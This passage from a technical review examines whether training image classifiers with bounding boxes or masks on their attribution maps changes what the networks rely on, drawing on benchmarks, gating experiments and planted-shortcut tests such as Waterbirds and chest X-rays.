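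*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) gives reference values for 1,000 ImageNet photographs. A randomly placed peak falls inside the box with a probability of 0.59, while a uniform map has 0.18 of its attribution within the outline. For a ResNet-50, eight of eleven attribution methods scored at least 0.92 in the pointing game with boxes, which leaves little room to distinguish between them. When the benchmark measured the share of attribution within the outline, no method exceeded 0.60 on any network. The benchmark takes absolute values before computing this share, so evidence against the class also counts. Changing the mask changes both the scale and the lowest meaningful score, so a result is easy to misread without its reference value.

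The SegEPG of 0.33 means that, on average, two-thirds of the attribution inside the boxes was not on the object, even though the network had trained with guidance. This fits poorly with both studies' conclusion that the Energy loss by itself directs attribution to the object within the box. The sample is small and there was no unguided network for comparison, so the result does not refute that conclusion, but it suggests that beating $L_1$ on this score is a modest achievement.

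Sauter and colleagues also asked whether outlines are worth their cost if a few annotated images are enough. They trained B-cos networks on VOC with outlines for 8% of the images, boxes for 8%, or boxes for all. Both networks trained with boxes did better than the one trained with outlines. Sauter and colleagues suggest that the context around the object inside a box helps the network. With only one run per condition, the result is weak support for preferring boxes, but it gives no reason to pay for outlines.

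### Is Energy\* more than a smaller guidance weight?

Sauter and colleagues obtained a higher F1 and a lower EPG on VOC with the Energy\* loss than with the Energy loss. The Energy\* loss divides the EPG by the square root of the box area, which weakens guidance overall, so a smaller guidance weight might have had the same effect.

Their settings make it possible to estimate how much weaker the guidance was. They list a guidance weight of 0.5 for both losses, and the images measure 224 by 224 pixels. The Energy\* loss then has the same gradient as the Energy loss with a weight of

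$$\lambda_{\text{effective}} = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{\text{box area}}}$$

| Box size in pixels | Effective weight with Energy\* | Weight with Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| 50 × 50 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 112 × 112 | 0.0045 | 0.5 |
| 224 × 224 | 0.0022 | 0.5 |

The original weights for fully annotated data ranged from 0.0005 to 0.005. For boxes of 100 by 100 pixels or more, the Energy\* loss therefore falls within the original range, while the plain Energy loss in this comparison had 100 times the largest original weight. Such a strong loss should raise the EPG and worsen classification, and the comparison may show little more than that.

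Unlike a smaller uniform weight, the Energy\* loss gives a 50 × 50 box about 4.5 times the weight of a box that fills the image. This could be useful, since maps for small objects usually have the most room for improvement. One could test this by training with the plain Energy loss at several smaller weights and comparing the Pareto fronts. If the plain loss's front passes through the Energy\* result, dividing by box size has added nothing. If the Energy\* loss reaches a higher EPG at the same F1, the reweighting itself helps. Sauter and colleagues acknowledge that they would need further experiments to choose the guidance weight and the power of the box area.

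### When context is good evidence

Guidance discourages a classifier from using anything outside the box, although that context is often informative. In a survey by Sauter and colleagues, people judged whether the cars in six pictures were real or toys, first with each picture cropped to the car and then in full. The survey received 110 responses. Participants changed their answer 99 times after seeing the whole picture, and 80% of these changes were from wrong to right. The improvement in accuracy across the six pictures was statistically significant (p = 0.007).

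Toy cars are a good example because a realistic one can look just like a real car until something nearby reveals its size. But Sauter and colleagues chose the pictures as examples in which context should matter. Even with these pictures, the 99 changes amount to 15% of 660 answers, if everyone answered all six questions. The survey therefore shows that people sometimes need context, but not how often they need it in ordinary photographs or whether the classifiers in the benchmark lost F1 for this reason.

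Whether guidance should train a network to ignore the rider when identifying a bicycle depends on where people will use the network. The rider is a poor clue if the network will later have to identify bicycles without riders, but a reasonable one otherwise. The boxes are the same in both cases, and neither the EPG nor the F1 score on similar photographs shows which case applies.

### From better maps to different decisions

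The fronts reliably show how much F1 drops for a given EPG or IoU, and which loss function offers the best trade-off. They do not establish that guidance changes what a network bases its decisions on. On photographs with ordinary context, two networks can have the same F1 whether they use the bicycle, the rider or both, and EPG and IoU describe only their explanation maps. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) makes the same point about localisation scores for object detectors, which may use regions outside the box to find an object.

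Testing the model's output would address the question more directly, and VOC already has suitable bounding boxes. Kohlbrenner and colleagues covered either the object or everything around it with the dataset's average colour and measured how far the logit for the correct class fell. They tested two ordinary networks, one on VOC and one on ImageNet, to find out whether localisation was a fair way to judge attribution methods. Covering the object consistently lowered the logit more, especially when the object was small.

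Running the same test before and after guidance would show whether the background had become less important to the logit. If the network has actually stopped relying on the rider, the logit should fall less when the background is removed. As in the waterbird example, replacing the background with a different real one would be more convincing than blanking it out. Waterbirds-100 provides such replacements, and both studies found that accuracy on its images of birds in front of the wrong background was higher after guidance.

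## Comparing supervision of the map with supervision of the network's features

A rise in the EPG is weak evidence that the network's features have changed if training optimised the same map that produces the score. Researchers can get stronger evidence by using the boxes to train another part of the network and computing the map only afterwards. If the map still improves, a change in the features is a more likely explanation, because training did not fit the map directly to the boxes.

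A group at Adelaide University compared the two kinds of supervision in *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization*, using the same boxes and the same network for both. Their method, Box-Guided Evidence Routing, trains a gate on the last feature map and passes the classification through it. They also trained the attribution map directly.

### How the gate works

A ResNet-50 turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, with 2,048 feature values in each cell. Normally the network averages the 49 cells, and a linear classifier computes the logits from the average. Routing weights each cell before the averaging. Call the feature values in cell $u$ the vector $z_u$, and the number of cells $n$. The gate value $G_u$ and the logit $f_k$ are then

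$$G_u = \sigma(v \cdot z_u + b), \qquad f_k = \frac{1}{n} \sum_u G_u \, (w_k \cdot z_u) + c_k$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, $v$ and $b$ are the gate's weights and bias, and $w_k$ and $c_k$ are the classifier's weights and bias for class $k$. A cell with a gate value near 0 contributes almost nothing to any class.

The boxes train only the gate values, through a balanced cross-entropy loss. With $M$ for the cells inside the box, and apart from some limits on extreme values, the loss is

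$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gate}} = -\frac{1}{2} \left( \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{u \in M} \log G_u + \frac{1}{n - |M|} \sum_{u \notin M} \log (1 - G_u) \right)$$

The two averages have equal weight, so a large background does not outweigh a small bird. The total training loss is the classification loss plus twice this loss. After training, the group computes Grad-CAM for the predicted class from the features $z_u$ before the gate. The loss does not use Grad-CAM, and the network needs no boxes at test time.

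### The same boxes on the map and on the gate

The main comparison uses CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species with 5,794 test images. Its main score, MaxBoxAccV2, measures how well a box drawn from the map matches the annotated one. The evaluator thresholds each map at 21 levels and draws boxes around the connected regions that remain. It counts a hit if the IoU reaches a required value $\delta$, takes the threshold with the most hits over the whole test set, and averages the results for three values of $\delta$:

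$$\mathrm{MaxBoxAccV2} = \frac{1}{3} \sum_{\delta \in \{0.3,\, 0.5,\, 0.7\}} \; \max_{\tau} \; \frac{\#\{\text{images with IoU} \geq \delta \text{ at threshold } \tau\}}{\#\{\text{images}\}}$$

The figures below are averages over three training runs. Energy in the box is the EPG.

| Use of the boxes | Accuracy | Energy in the box | MaxBoxAccV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (labels only) | 0.749 | 0.788 | 0.584 |
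| Energy loss on the map | 0.747 | 0.866 | 0.651 |
| Dice loss on the map | 0.748 | 0.786 | 0.696 |
| Cross-entropy on the map | 0.737 | 0.837 | 0.769 |
| Energy loss on the gate | 0.750 | 0.859 | 0.658 |
| Dice loss on the gate | 0.749 | 0.829 | 0.690 |
| Cross-entropy on the gate | 0.748 | 0.840 | 0.715 |

(The Dice loss rewards overlap between two regions, much as IoU does. The energy loss on the gate also includes a term that controls how much of the gate is open.)

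Training the gate with cross-entropy raised the map's score from 0.584 to 0.715 and hardly changed accuracy. On Stanford Dogs, a dataset of dog breeds, the score rose from 0.757 to 0.832. The choice of loss mattered at least as much as where it was applied. With the energy and Dice losses, supervising the gate gave nearly the same box overlap as supervising the map. Only cross-entropy gave clearly better overlap when applied to the map.

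The energy loss on the map has the highest energy score but lower box overlap than both cross-entropy versions. As in Rao and colleagues' benchmark, the ranking depends on which score is used. The Dice loss on the map is an extreme case, since it raised box overlap by 0.112 without raising the energy score.

Cross-entropy on the map gave the best overlap but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Part of that drop comes from the chosen guidance weight. In a single run with half the weight, supervising the map gave an overlap score of 0.740 and an accuracy of 0.745, compared with 0.717 and 0.747 in a single run with the gate at its full weight. Direct supervision of the map is therefore a reasonable choice when good maps are the main goal. The gate's advantage is that its result is harder to explain as a fit to the map.

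### What the controls rule out

The gate might move the map without any change in the features. To test this, the Adelaide group took a network trained on labels alone, froze everything up to the last feature map, and trained only the gate and the linear classifier. This raised MaxBoxAccV2 to 0.597 and produced a tenth of the full gain, so most of the improvement requires changes to the features.

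The network might also learn only that birds tend to be near the centre of a photograph. To test this, the group gave each training image the box from another image. The overlap score rose to 0.619, about a quarter of the gain from correct boxes, so correct boxes matter for overlap. They matter much less for the energy score (EPG), which rose from 0.788 to 0.829 with the wrong boxes and to 0.840 with the right ones, so wrong boxes produced about four-fifths of the gain. A learned preference for the centre of the image is therefore a more serious alternative explanation for EPG results, such as the large gain Rao and colleagues found with 25 annotated photographs.

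In a third control, the boxes still trained the gate, but the classifier ignored the gate and used the ordinary average of the features. The map scored 0.683, achieving 76% of the full gain. Since the gate no longer affected the logits, the improvement must have come through the features that the gate and the classifier share. Routing the classification through the gate added the remaining 0.032. A version of the gate that only amplified the selected cells scored 0.714, so the gate does not need to shut out the background completely to produce this additional gain.

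The last control concerns Grad-CAM itself. Although the map uses features from before the gate, its weights come from the gradient of the logit, and that gradient passes through the gate. A change in $z_u$ affects the logit directly and also by changing $G_u$. Averaging the gradient over all cells gives the Grad-CAM weights

$$\alpha^k = \mu \, w_k + \beta_k \, v$$

where $\mu$ is positive and $\beta_k$ depends on the image. The first term gives the usual map for the class. The second adds a multiple of $v \cdot z_u$, which is the gate's own output before the bias and the S-shaped function. Grad-CAM could therefore contain a copy of the gate, which the boxes did train. Holding the gate values constant during differentiation removes the second term. For the ResNet-50, the score then fell only from 0.715 to 0.712, and the two versions of the map were almost identical.

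### Networks where the result does not carry over

The copy did appear in Swin-T, the transformer whose score collapsed in this check. Routing raised its score from 0.280 to 0.896, far above any ResNet-50 score, but the map had a correlation of 0.91 with the gate. A loss can therefore shape a map even when the map is not part of the loss. Without routing, Swin-T reached only 0.317. ConvNeXt-T, a recent convolutional network, passed the check, but routing lowered its score from 0.291 to 0.253.

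In *Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization*, Rezvani Boroujeni, Saraf and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on the network in photographs of glass bottles. They used defect masks to train the average activation of the last convolutional layer, then computed Grad-CAM separately. Their score, pixel AUROC, is the probability that a random defect pixel has a higher value than a random non-defect pixel, so 0.5 is chance. For EfficientNetB0 with extra synthetic training images, the trained activation map improved from 0.531 to 0.627, but Grad-CAM improved only from 0.752 to 0.772, an increase that was not statistically significant.

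Only ResNet-50, of the four networks, had a significant gain in Grad-CAM localisation, from 0.543 to 0.579 with real images alone, and Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons. ResNet-50 was also the weakest classifier. Each training run had only 9 to 12 defective bottles for testing localisation, so a small transfer in the other networks remains possible.

For its medical experiments, the Adelaide group used another convolutional network, DenseNet-121, and two collections of chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes. The group computed the maps for the "abnormal" logit on X-rays known to contain an abnormality.

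| Use of the boxes | VinDr: energy in the box | VinDr: MaxBoxAccV2 | RSNA: energy in the box | RSNA: MaxBoxAccV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.147 | 0.142 | 0.189 | 0.200 |
| Energy loss on the map | 0.390 | 0.255 | 0.565 | 0.361 |
| Cross-entropy on the map | 0.402 | 0.361 | 0.568 | 0.420 |
| Cross-entropy on the gate | 0.263 | 0.209 | 0.379 | 0.427 |

Training the gate improved the maps here too, although abnormalities are often small and away from the centre. Holding the gate constant preserved 78% of the gain in box overlap on VinDr and 94% on RSNA. Direct supervision was clearly better on VinDr. On RSNA, the two cross-entropy methods had similar box overlap, but the map loss gave a much higher energy score.

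The networks also separated normal from abnormal X-rays slightly better after either kind of supervision, but each method was run only three times, so their ranking is uncertain. Faruqui and Dubey likewise found better Grad-CAM alignment in all four of their networks, but the effects on classification were mixed.

### Whether reliance changed with the map

The controls show that the ResNet-50's features changed. To find out whether its decisions depended less on the background, the Adelaide group damaged parts of 1,000 bird photographs with noise or blur. With the background heavily damaged, the network with the gate classified 72.0% correctly and the label-only network 71.1%, a smaller difference than the variation between training runs. With the bird damaged instead, the figures were 2.1% and 4.8%, so the label-only network apparently got slightly more information from the intact background.

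A second test used ten kinds of damage and also included supervision of the map. Map supervision and the gate both used the energy loss. With the bird damaged, accuracy was 12.7% for training on labels only, 11.6% for map supervision and 9.8% for the gate. With the background damaged, it was 72.0%, 73.0% and 73.3%. Both kinds of supervision therefore made the network rely slightly more on the bird and slightly less on the background, as intended.

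The group also built a harder test by placing photographed cats and dogs on backgrounds from a separate set of images, so that the background predicted the species during training. They trained networks with cross-entropy on the gate or on the map, then replaced the backgrounds. This changed the prediction in about 74% of cases with either method. When the networks saw only the animal, their accuracy was between 50% and 52%, no better than guessing.

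Supervising the map put 61.5% of the attribution in the box and gave a MaxBoxAccV2 of 0.503, compared with 34.8% and 0.235 for the gate. This much better map came with no reduction in dependence on the background. The group gives no flip rate for a label-only network, but such a network could hardly have done worse on the animals alone.

This failure can still occur with routing, because the gate can close every cell outside the box while the cells over the animal still carry information about the background, as in the waterbird example. The classification loss does not penalise that information as long as the background predicts the label.

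In a related experiment on CUB, the Adelaide group used the boxes to change the training images, blacking out everything outside the box. This barely improved the map (from 0.588 to 0.595 under a slightly different evaluation), so it would be a poor use of the boxes if judged by the map. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 0.749 to 0.723.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, also measured behaviour, using images with planted shortcuts. Training on views that showed only the object raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points when the shortcut no longer predicted the label. Losses on the map improved the maps most, increasing the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 points, but they raised this accuracy by at most 1.6 points.

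### A map loss that improved robustness

Supervising the map can nevertheless change a model's decisions. In *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) briefly retrained image classifiers with masks of meaningful parts, such as a bird's wings and beak. A language model proposed the parts for each class, and a segmentation model marked them in the images, so nobody had to draw masks by hand. The retraining used only 1,500 images, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes.

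Their loss for the map has the same two parts as the gate loss above. A concept term raises attribution inside the mask, and a background term, with more than twice the weight of the concept term, lowers it outside. The map comes from AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers. A third term, the consistency loss, keeps the model's predictions stable while the map changes. It is a cross-entropy loss that uses the model's own predicted class as the label.

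The table gives percent accuracy for ViT-B, a standard vision transformer. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that ordinary ImageNet models tend to misclassify. ObjectNet shows objects from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds.

| Training | ImageNet validation | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81.53 | 16.09 | 35.12 |
| All three terms | 82.57 | 24.11 | 42.29 |
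| Without the consistency loss | 79.82 | 17.96 | 39.65 |
| Without the concept term | 81.26 | 24.10 | 42.14 |
| Without the background term | 82.50 | 19.14 | 41.70 |

Elisha and colleagues report that without the consistency loss, the maps closely match the masks but accuracy drops severely, which they call a collapse. Their table shows a milder effect, with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images 1.7 points below the original model's and ObjectNet accuracy still 4.5 points above it. The map terms can therefore improve robustness on their own, but they work better with a term that protects the classification.

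On ImageNet-A, the background term accounts for most of the gain, and removing the concept term makes no difference. On ObjectNet, removing either term reduces the gain by less than a point. The comparison does not include a model trained with the consistency loss alone, which would show how much of that gain depends on the map. It also lacks a control with shuffled masks like the one in the bird experiments.

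Accuracy also improved on classes left out of the retraining. Averaged over four models, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by 8.0 points for those classes and by 7.3 points for the classes that were included. The improvement therefore probably did not come from memorising details of the 1,500 images.

The evidence for using parts instead of whole objects is weaker. In a separate comparison, ViT-B scored 26.05% on ImageNet-A with part masks and 24.12% with object masks. But the two published figures for part masks, 26.05% and 24.11%, differ by at least as much.

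### Better decisions without boxes

*AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) trains on image labels alone, without boxes or a loss on the map. It adds small networks that predict, at several depths, which locations of the feature maps to keep and which to set to zero. The networks can learn these masks from the labels because keeping the wrong locations makes the classification worse. An optional loss gradually limits the share of locations that a mask may keep, for example to 25% or 35%. Alshami and colleagues computed the EPG from Grad-CAM only after training, so no gain in EPG can come from fitting the annotations.

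The experiments use Waterbirds-100 and Waterbirds-95, where 5% of the training images don't show the bird against its usual type of background. The table gives results for ConvNeXt-tiny in percent. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the model classifies least accurately.

| Training | Waterbirds-100: worst group | Waterbirds-100: EPG | Waterbirds-95: worst group | Waterbirds-95: EPG |
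|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.6 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 68.3 |
| Three masks, 25% kept | 73.6 | 60.1 | 91.2 | 77.1 |
| Three masks, 35% kept | 77.1 | 57.2 | 90.7 | 63.0 |
| Two masks, 25% kept | 74.0 | 58.0 | 92.7 | 75.0 |
| Two masks, 35% kept | 78.1 | 68.5 | 92.3 | 71.7 |

Accuracy improved greatly in every row, but the EPG did not always improve with it. With three masks and 35% of locations kept, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-100 nearly doubled while the EPG stayed at 57.2%. On Waterbirds-95, the same configuration raised accuracy by nine points but lowered the EPG by five. The benefit also depended on the network. With ResNet-50, using three masks raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-100 from 41.3% to 52.2%, although results varied widely between runs, and using two masks did not improve it.

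Mask size affected EPG much more than worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds-95, Alshami and colleagues trained models with three mask sizes, which kept between 10% and 40% of locations. EPG was 84.3% with the smallest masks and 41.7% with the largest, probably because a smaller mask leaves less room for attribution around the bird. Worst-group accuracy was 92.2% with the smallest masks and 90.7% with the largest. The ordinary network had an EPG of 63.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 79.6%. Selecting by EPG would therefore have favoured the ordinary network over the one with the largest masks, even though the ordinary network was 11 points less accurate on the worst group.

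## Tests with planted shortcuts

Waterbirds-100 is one of several experiments that test a model's behaviour directly. The experimenter plants a shortcut by pairing each class in the training images with a cue, such as a background, and then breaks the pairing in the test images. A model that depends on the cue loses accuracy on the test images, so the experimenter can detect the dependence without relying on an explanation map. The rewritten waterbird classifier, bird + 1 − land, fails this test despite its perfect EPG for waterbirds over water.

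The test covers only the shortcut the experimenter chose. A model can pass it and still use some other cue that predicts the label in both sets of images.

### Birds on the wrong background

Rao and colleagues trained on Waterbirds-100 with boxes for a random 1% of the training images. The published validation set contained birds on both backgrounds, but they rebuilt it with the same pairing of bird and background as the training set, so that they would not choose checkpoints using information about the test. They used a guidance weight of 0.05 and averaged the guided results over four runs. The table gives percent accuracy for B-cos networks with guidance at the input, next to the figures from the replication.

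| Training | Waterbirds on land | All test images | Replication: waterbirds on land | Replication: all test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 43.4 | 68.7 | 40.5 | 65.4 |
| Energy loss | 56.1 | 71.2 | 55.0 | 72.4 |
| $L_1$ loss | 51.1 | 69.5 | 52.1 | 70.1 |

Sauter and colleagues had to write their own code for this experiment and trained each network only once. The two separately written programs gave closely matching results, so a coding error or a lucky run is unlikely to explain the gain.

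Rao and colleagues call waterbirds on land the worst group, but their full results show that landbirds on water were harder for these networks. Accuracy on that group was 37.2% without guidance, 40.4% with the Energy loss and 37.0% with $L_1$. Worst-group accuracy usually means accuracy on the hardest group, so it rose by 3.2 points with the Energy loss, not 12.7, and did not rise with $L_1$. The overall figures imply that landbirds make up most of the test set, which explains why overall accuracy rose by only 2.5 points.

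Much of the dependence on the background also remained. Without guidance, the network recognised 96.5% of waterbirds on water and 43.4% of those on land, a gap of 53 points. The Energy loss reduced this gap to about 41 points. For landbirds, it reduced the gap from 62 points to 59.

### The same labels with the opposite mask

In a second version of the task, which Rao and colleagues call the reversed setting, the network has to classify the background, and the mask covers everything outside the box. The Energy loss raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 56.6% to 62.8% and overall accuracy from 80.1% to 83.6%. $L_1$ raised them to 58.8% and 82.2%. In the replication, the Energy loss again raised accuracy on waterbirds on land, from 59.5% to 63.1%, but $L_1$ lowered it to 57.2%.

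The reversed task also provides a control for the first one. Every landbird in the training set stands on land and every waterbird on water, so both tasks train on the same images with the same labels, and only the mask differs. The unguided network's accuracies on waterbirds on land therefore add up to 100% across the two tasks (43.4 + 56.6). When bird and background disagree, the share of images on which a network follows the bird is its accuracy in the first task and 100% minus its accuracy in the reversed task. The next table gives the results for the Energy loss.

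| Network and guided layer | Test images | No guidance | Mask on the bird | Mask on the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos, input | Landbirds on water | 37.2 | 40.4 | 29.8 |
| B-cos, input | Waterbirds on land | 43.4 | 56.1 | 37.2 |
| $\mathcal{X}$-DNN, input | Landbirds on water | 39.8 | 47.0 | 32.4 |
| $\mathcal{X}$-DNN, input | Waterbirds on land | 38.6 | 49.2 | 36.1 |
| Standard, input | Landbirds on water | 39.6 | 42.4 | 49.3 |
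| Standard, input | Waterbirds on land | 53.7 | 47.9 | 47.6 |
| Standard, final layer | Landbirds on water | 39.6 | 56.1 | 40.6 |
| Standard, final layer | Waterbirds on land | 53.7 | 60.7 | 43.5 |

For the B-cos network and the $\mathcal{X}$-DNN, switching the mask from the background to the bird made the network follow the bird in 11 to 19 more images per hundred. Both versions trained with the same loss, so the difference came from the mask's position, not from general side effects of the extra loss. This is the best evidence so far that training on a localisation score can change a model's decisions.

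The standard ResNet-50 did not respond in this way to guidance at the input. On landbirds, its predictions followed the bird more often with the mask on the background. On waterbirds, they followed the bird less often with either mask than with no guidance. Guidance at the final layer worked much better. With the Energy loss, it raised the network's overall accuracy from 70.8% to 78.1%, the largest gain in the experiment. The $L_1$ loss reached 77.8%, so the result supports guiding an ordinary network at its last layer more than it supports the Energy loss. Results varied between runs, with standard deviations of up to about 10 points on single groups.

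Even this network followed the background in about four out of ten images in which bird and background disagreed. Rao and colleagues describe the guidance as soft and show a guided network that still focuses on the wrong feature and gives the wrong answer. They report accuracies and example maps for this dataset but no EPG scores, so it is unclear from this experiment whether the networks with the best maps also classified the images best.

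### Crosses and chest X-rays

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021) measured both in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They trained ResNet-18 networks on three tasks with planted shortcuts, and gave each network masks of the relevant region during training only. They scored classification by AUC, the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen positive image higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a network that follows a reversed shortcut can fall to 0.

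Two of their methods penalise gradients outside the mask. One is the penalty from *Right for the Right Reasons*, RRR for short. The other, GradMask, uses the difference between the two class scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GradMask}} = \Big\lVert (1 - M) \odot \frac{\partial\, |f_0(X) - f_1(X)|}{\partial X} \Big\rVert_2$$

Their own method, ActDiff, does not use a map. It makes a second copy of the image, $X_{\text{masked}}$, in which the pixels outside the mask are in random order, and penalises any difference between the network's internal features $h$ for the two versions:

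$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ActDiff}} = \big\lVert h(X_{\text{masked}}) - h(X) \big\rVert_2$$

A fourth method has the same aim but trains a second network to distinguish the two versions by their features, while training the classifier to prevent this. As a control, Viviano and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier on the shuffled copies alone.

In the first task, which was synthetic, each image contained one or two crosses and the network had to tell which. In the training images, a small box always stood in the lower left corner if there was one cross and in the lower right corner if there were two. The test images reversed this rule. Ordinary training produced an AUC of about 0, so the network had learned only the position of the box. All four methods that used the masks moved the attribution away from the box and improved the AUC, although training with GradMask and RRR was unstable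 and never reached the best results. Across all training runs, networks with better attribution maps also tended to classify better. The exception was the control, which learned to count crosses but still had attribution on the box.

The second task was to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from a Spanish and an American collection. The Spanish collection supplied 90% of the images with the condition in training and 10% in testing. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where the two collections visibly differ. The third task was to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was the direction of the X-ray, front to back or back to front. Its link to pneumonia was reversed between training and testing in the same way. The masks were boxes drawn by radiologists.

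The table shows the results on the reversed test sets, averaged over ten runs. To compute the IoU, Viviano and colleagues kept the *n* highest gradient values, where *n* is the number of pixels in the mask.

| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: IoU | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
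| Second network | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

On the heart task, ActDiff and GradMask improved both the map and the AUC. The planted shortcut lowered an ordinary network's AUC from 0.93 to 0.70, and the two methods recovered only 0.03 and 0.04 of that loss. The control had the best AUC, but its map was no better than the baseline's. In a version of the task without the shortcut, GradMask raised the IoU from 0.48 to 0.55 and the AUC from 0.93 to 0.94.

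On pneumonia, GradMask's attribution maps had the highest overlap, but its AUC was no better than guessing. ActDiff had the highest AUC and slightly less overlap than ordinary training. Viviano and colleagues conclude that attribution maps do not reliably show whether a model has learned a shortcut.

Although GradMask reached an AUC of only 0.49, it removed most of the reversed shortcut's effect. The ordinary network had an AUC of 0.20 because it followed that shortcut and usually ranked healthy patients above sick ones. The network trained with GradMask scored higher but had no useful evidence of pneumonia to use instead of the shortcut.

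The ActDiff penalty also may not have caused the improvement on pneumonia. In an additional, wider search of settings, Viviano and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.71 with the penalty multiplied by about $10^{-12}$. They suspect that the penalty is very strong on this dataset because the boxes are small, but a penalty scaled down that far can hardly have influenced training through its gradient. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also differed between the runs. It was about 0.00002 for this network and 0.01 for the ordinary one. If that difference produced the gain, ActDiff's result is little evidence about the use of masks, though it would still show that a network can stop following a shortcut without any improvement in its map.

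### Three kinds of shortcut and four outcomes

Dembinsky and colleagues tested more kinds of shortcut under the same conditions. They pasted small pictures of clothing from ten classes onto photographs and trained networks to name the garment. The three shortcuts were a coloured square in the upper left corner, the type of photograph in the background, and a colour tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the garment with a probability of 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95 in the training images, and 0.1 in the shifted test images, which is chance for ten classes. The networks were a ResNet-18 trained from scratch and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

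They took their training objectives from VisFIS, a method for visual question answering, and tested each one separately. Two of them use the outline of the garment to change the training images. *Sufficiency* trains the network to name the garment when everything around it is a uniform colour, and *Uncertainty* trains it to give equal probabilities to all classes when the garment is missing. The other two act on a map of plain input gradients. *Alignment* rewards similarity between the map and the outline, and *Invariance* penalises attribution outside it:

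$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Inv}} = \sum_p (1 - M_p)\, a_p$$

Here $a_p$ is the absolute gradient at location $p$ after normalisation. If the normalised values add up to 1, the loss equals one minus the share of attribution inside the outline, which is the same form as the Energy loss. The results from Dembinsky and colleagues are therefore relevant to training on the share of attribution inside a mask. They are not a direct test of the Energy loss, because that loss ignores negative attribution and Rao and colleagues applied it to other kinds of map.

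The first outcome was accuracy on the shifted test images. Foreground-only training (Sufficiency) improved it most clearly, with average gains of up to 4.8 percentage points, compared with at most 1.6 for the map losses. The gains appeared mainly where the shortcut was strong, and no objective improved accuracy notably without a planted shortcut. Foreground-only training worked best against the square and strongly predictive backgrounds, which disappear when everything around the garment is removed. It did less well against the tint, which also covers the garment, and the map losses were more competitive there. Several of the gains came with lower accuracy on test images that kept the shortcut.

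The second outcome was reliance on the garment, which they measured with a foreground-preference score:

$$\Phi = A_{\text{FG}} - A_{\text{SC}}$$

$A_{\text{FG}}$ is the accuracy on images that contain only the garment, and $A_{\text{SC}}$ is the accuracy on images that contain only the shortcut. A network that names 80% of the garments correctly from the garment alone and 30% from the shortcut alone scores +50 points, while accuracies of 40% and 95% give −55 points. A change in either accuracy can raise the score, so Dembinsky and colleagues also report the two separately. Uncertainty, for example, sometimes lowered both, which does not show that the network used the garment better.

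Foreground-only training had the most reliable gains in this score too, again for squares and strongly predictive backgrounds. But the comparison favours it, because it trained on the same type of garment-only images used in this test. Accuracy on the shifted images is a fairer comparison, since none of the objectives used training images with the cue assigned at random.

Dembinsky and colleagues measured the third outcome, plausibility, as the share of absolute attribution inside the outline. The map losses did clearly better, with average gains of up to 14 points. To see whether the gains were specific to the map used in training, they repeated the measurement with six explanation methods. The improvement carried over well to SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which also rely on gradients. It was weaker and less consistent for Occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which hide parts of the image and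 record how the output changes. If the network had stopped using the shortcut, hiding it should have changed the output less, and these three methods should have shown that too. The weaker transfer suggests that some of the improvement was specific to gradient maps.

The last outcome was faithfulness. The test changes pixels step by step, once from most to least important according to the map and once in the opposite order, and records after each step whether the network still predicts the same class. Let $C_i$ be 1 if it does after step $i$ and 0 if not. The score is

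$$\mathrm{DDS} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big( C_i^{\text{least first}} - C_i^{\text{most first}} \big) \Big( \frac{n - i + 1}{n} \Big)^3$$

The cubed factor gives the early steps the most weight. If a map is faithful, the prediction changes early when the most important pixels are removed first, and late when they are removed last.

The map losses improved faithfulness for some gradient methods on the ResNet-18, but much less consistently than they improved plausibility. With backgrounds that matched the garment 95% of the time, foreground-only training raised both accuracy and foreground preference, but faithfulness fell for all six explanation methods. Faithfulness also fell when Dembinsky and colleagues combined all four objectives against the coloured square, although accuracy, foreground preference and plausibility all improved. They suggest that training moved the map towards the garment further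 than it moved the network's behaviour. The unguided network's map had been faithful because it marked the square, which the network was using.

The transformer led to the same overall conclusions, although its accuracy started higher and left less room for improvement. All these results come from synthetic images with a single type of training map. Dembinsky and colleagues caution that other maps might produce a different balance between the four outcomes.

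### Wrong regions in visual question answering

If a localisation loss works by directing a model to the relevant region, directing the model to an irrelevant region should not help. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested this on systems that answer questions about images. Their dataset, VQA-CP v2, has a language shortcut. For yes-or-no questions, "no" is the more common answer in the training set and "yes" in the test set, so a model that guesses from the wording does badly on the test set.

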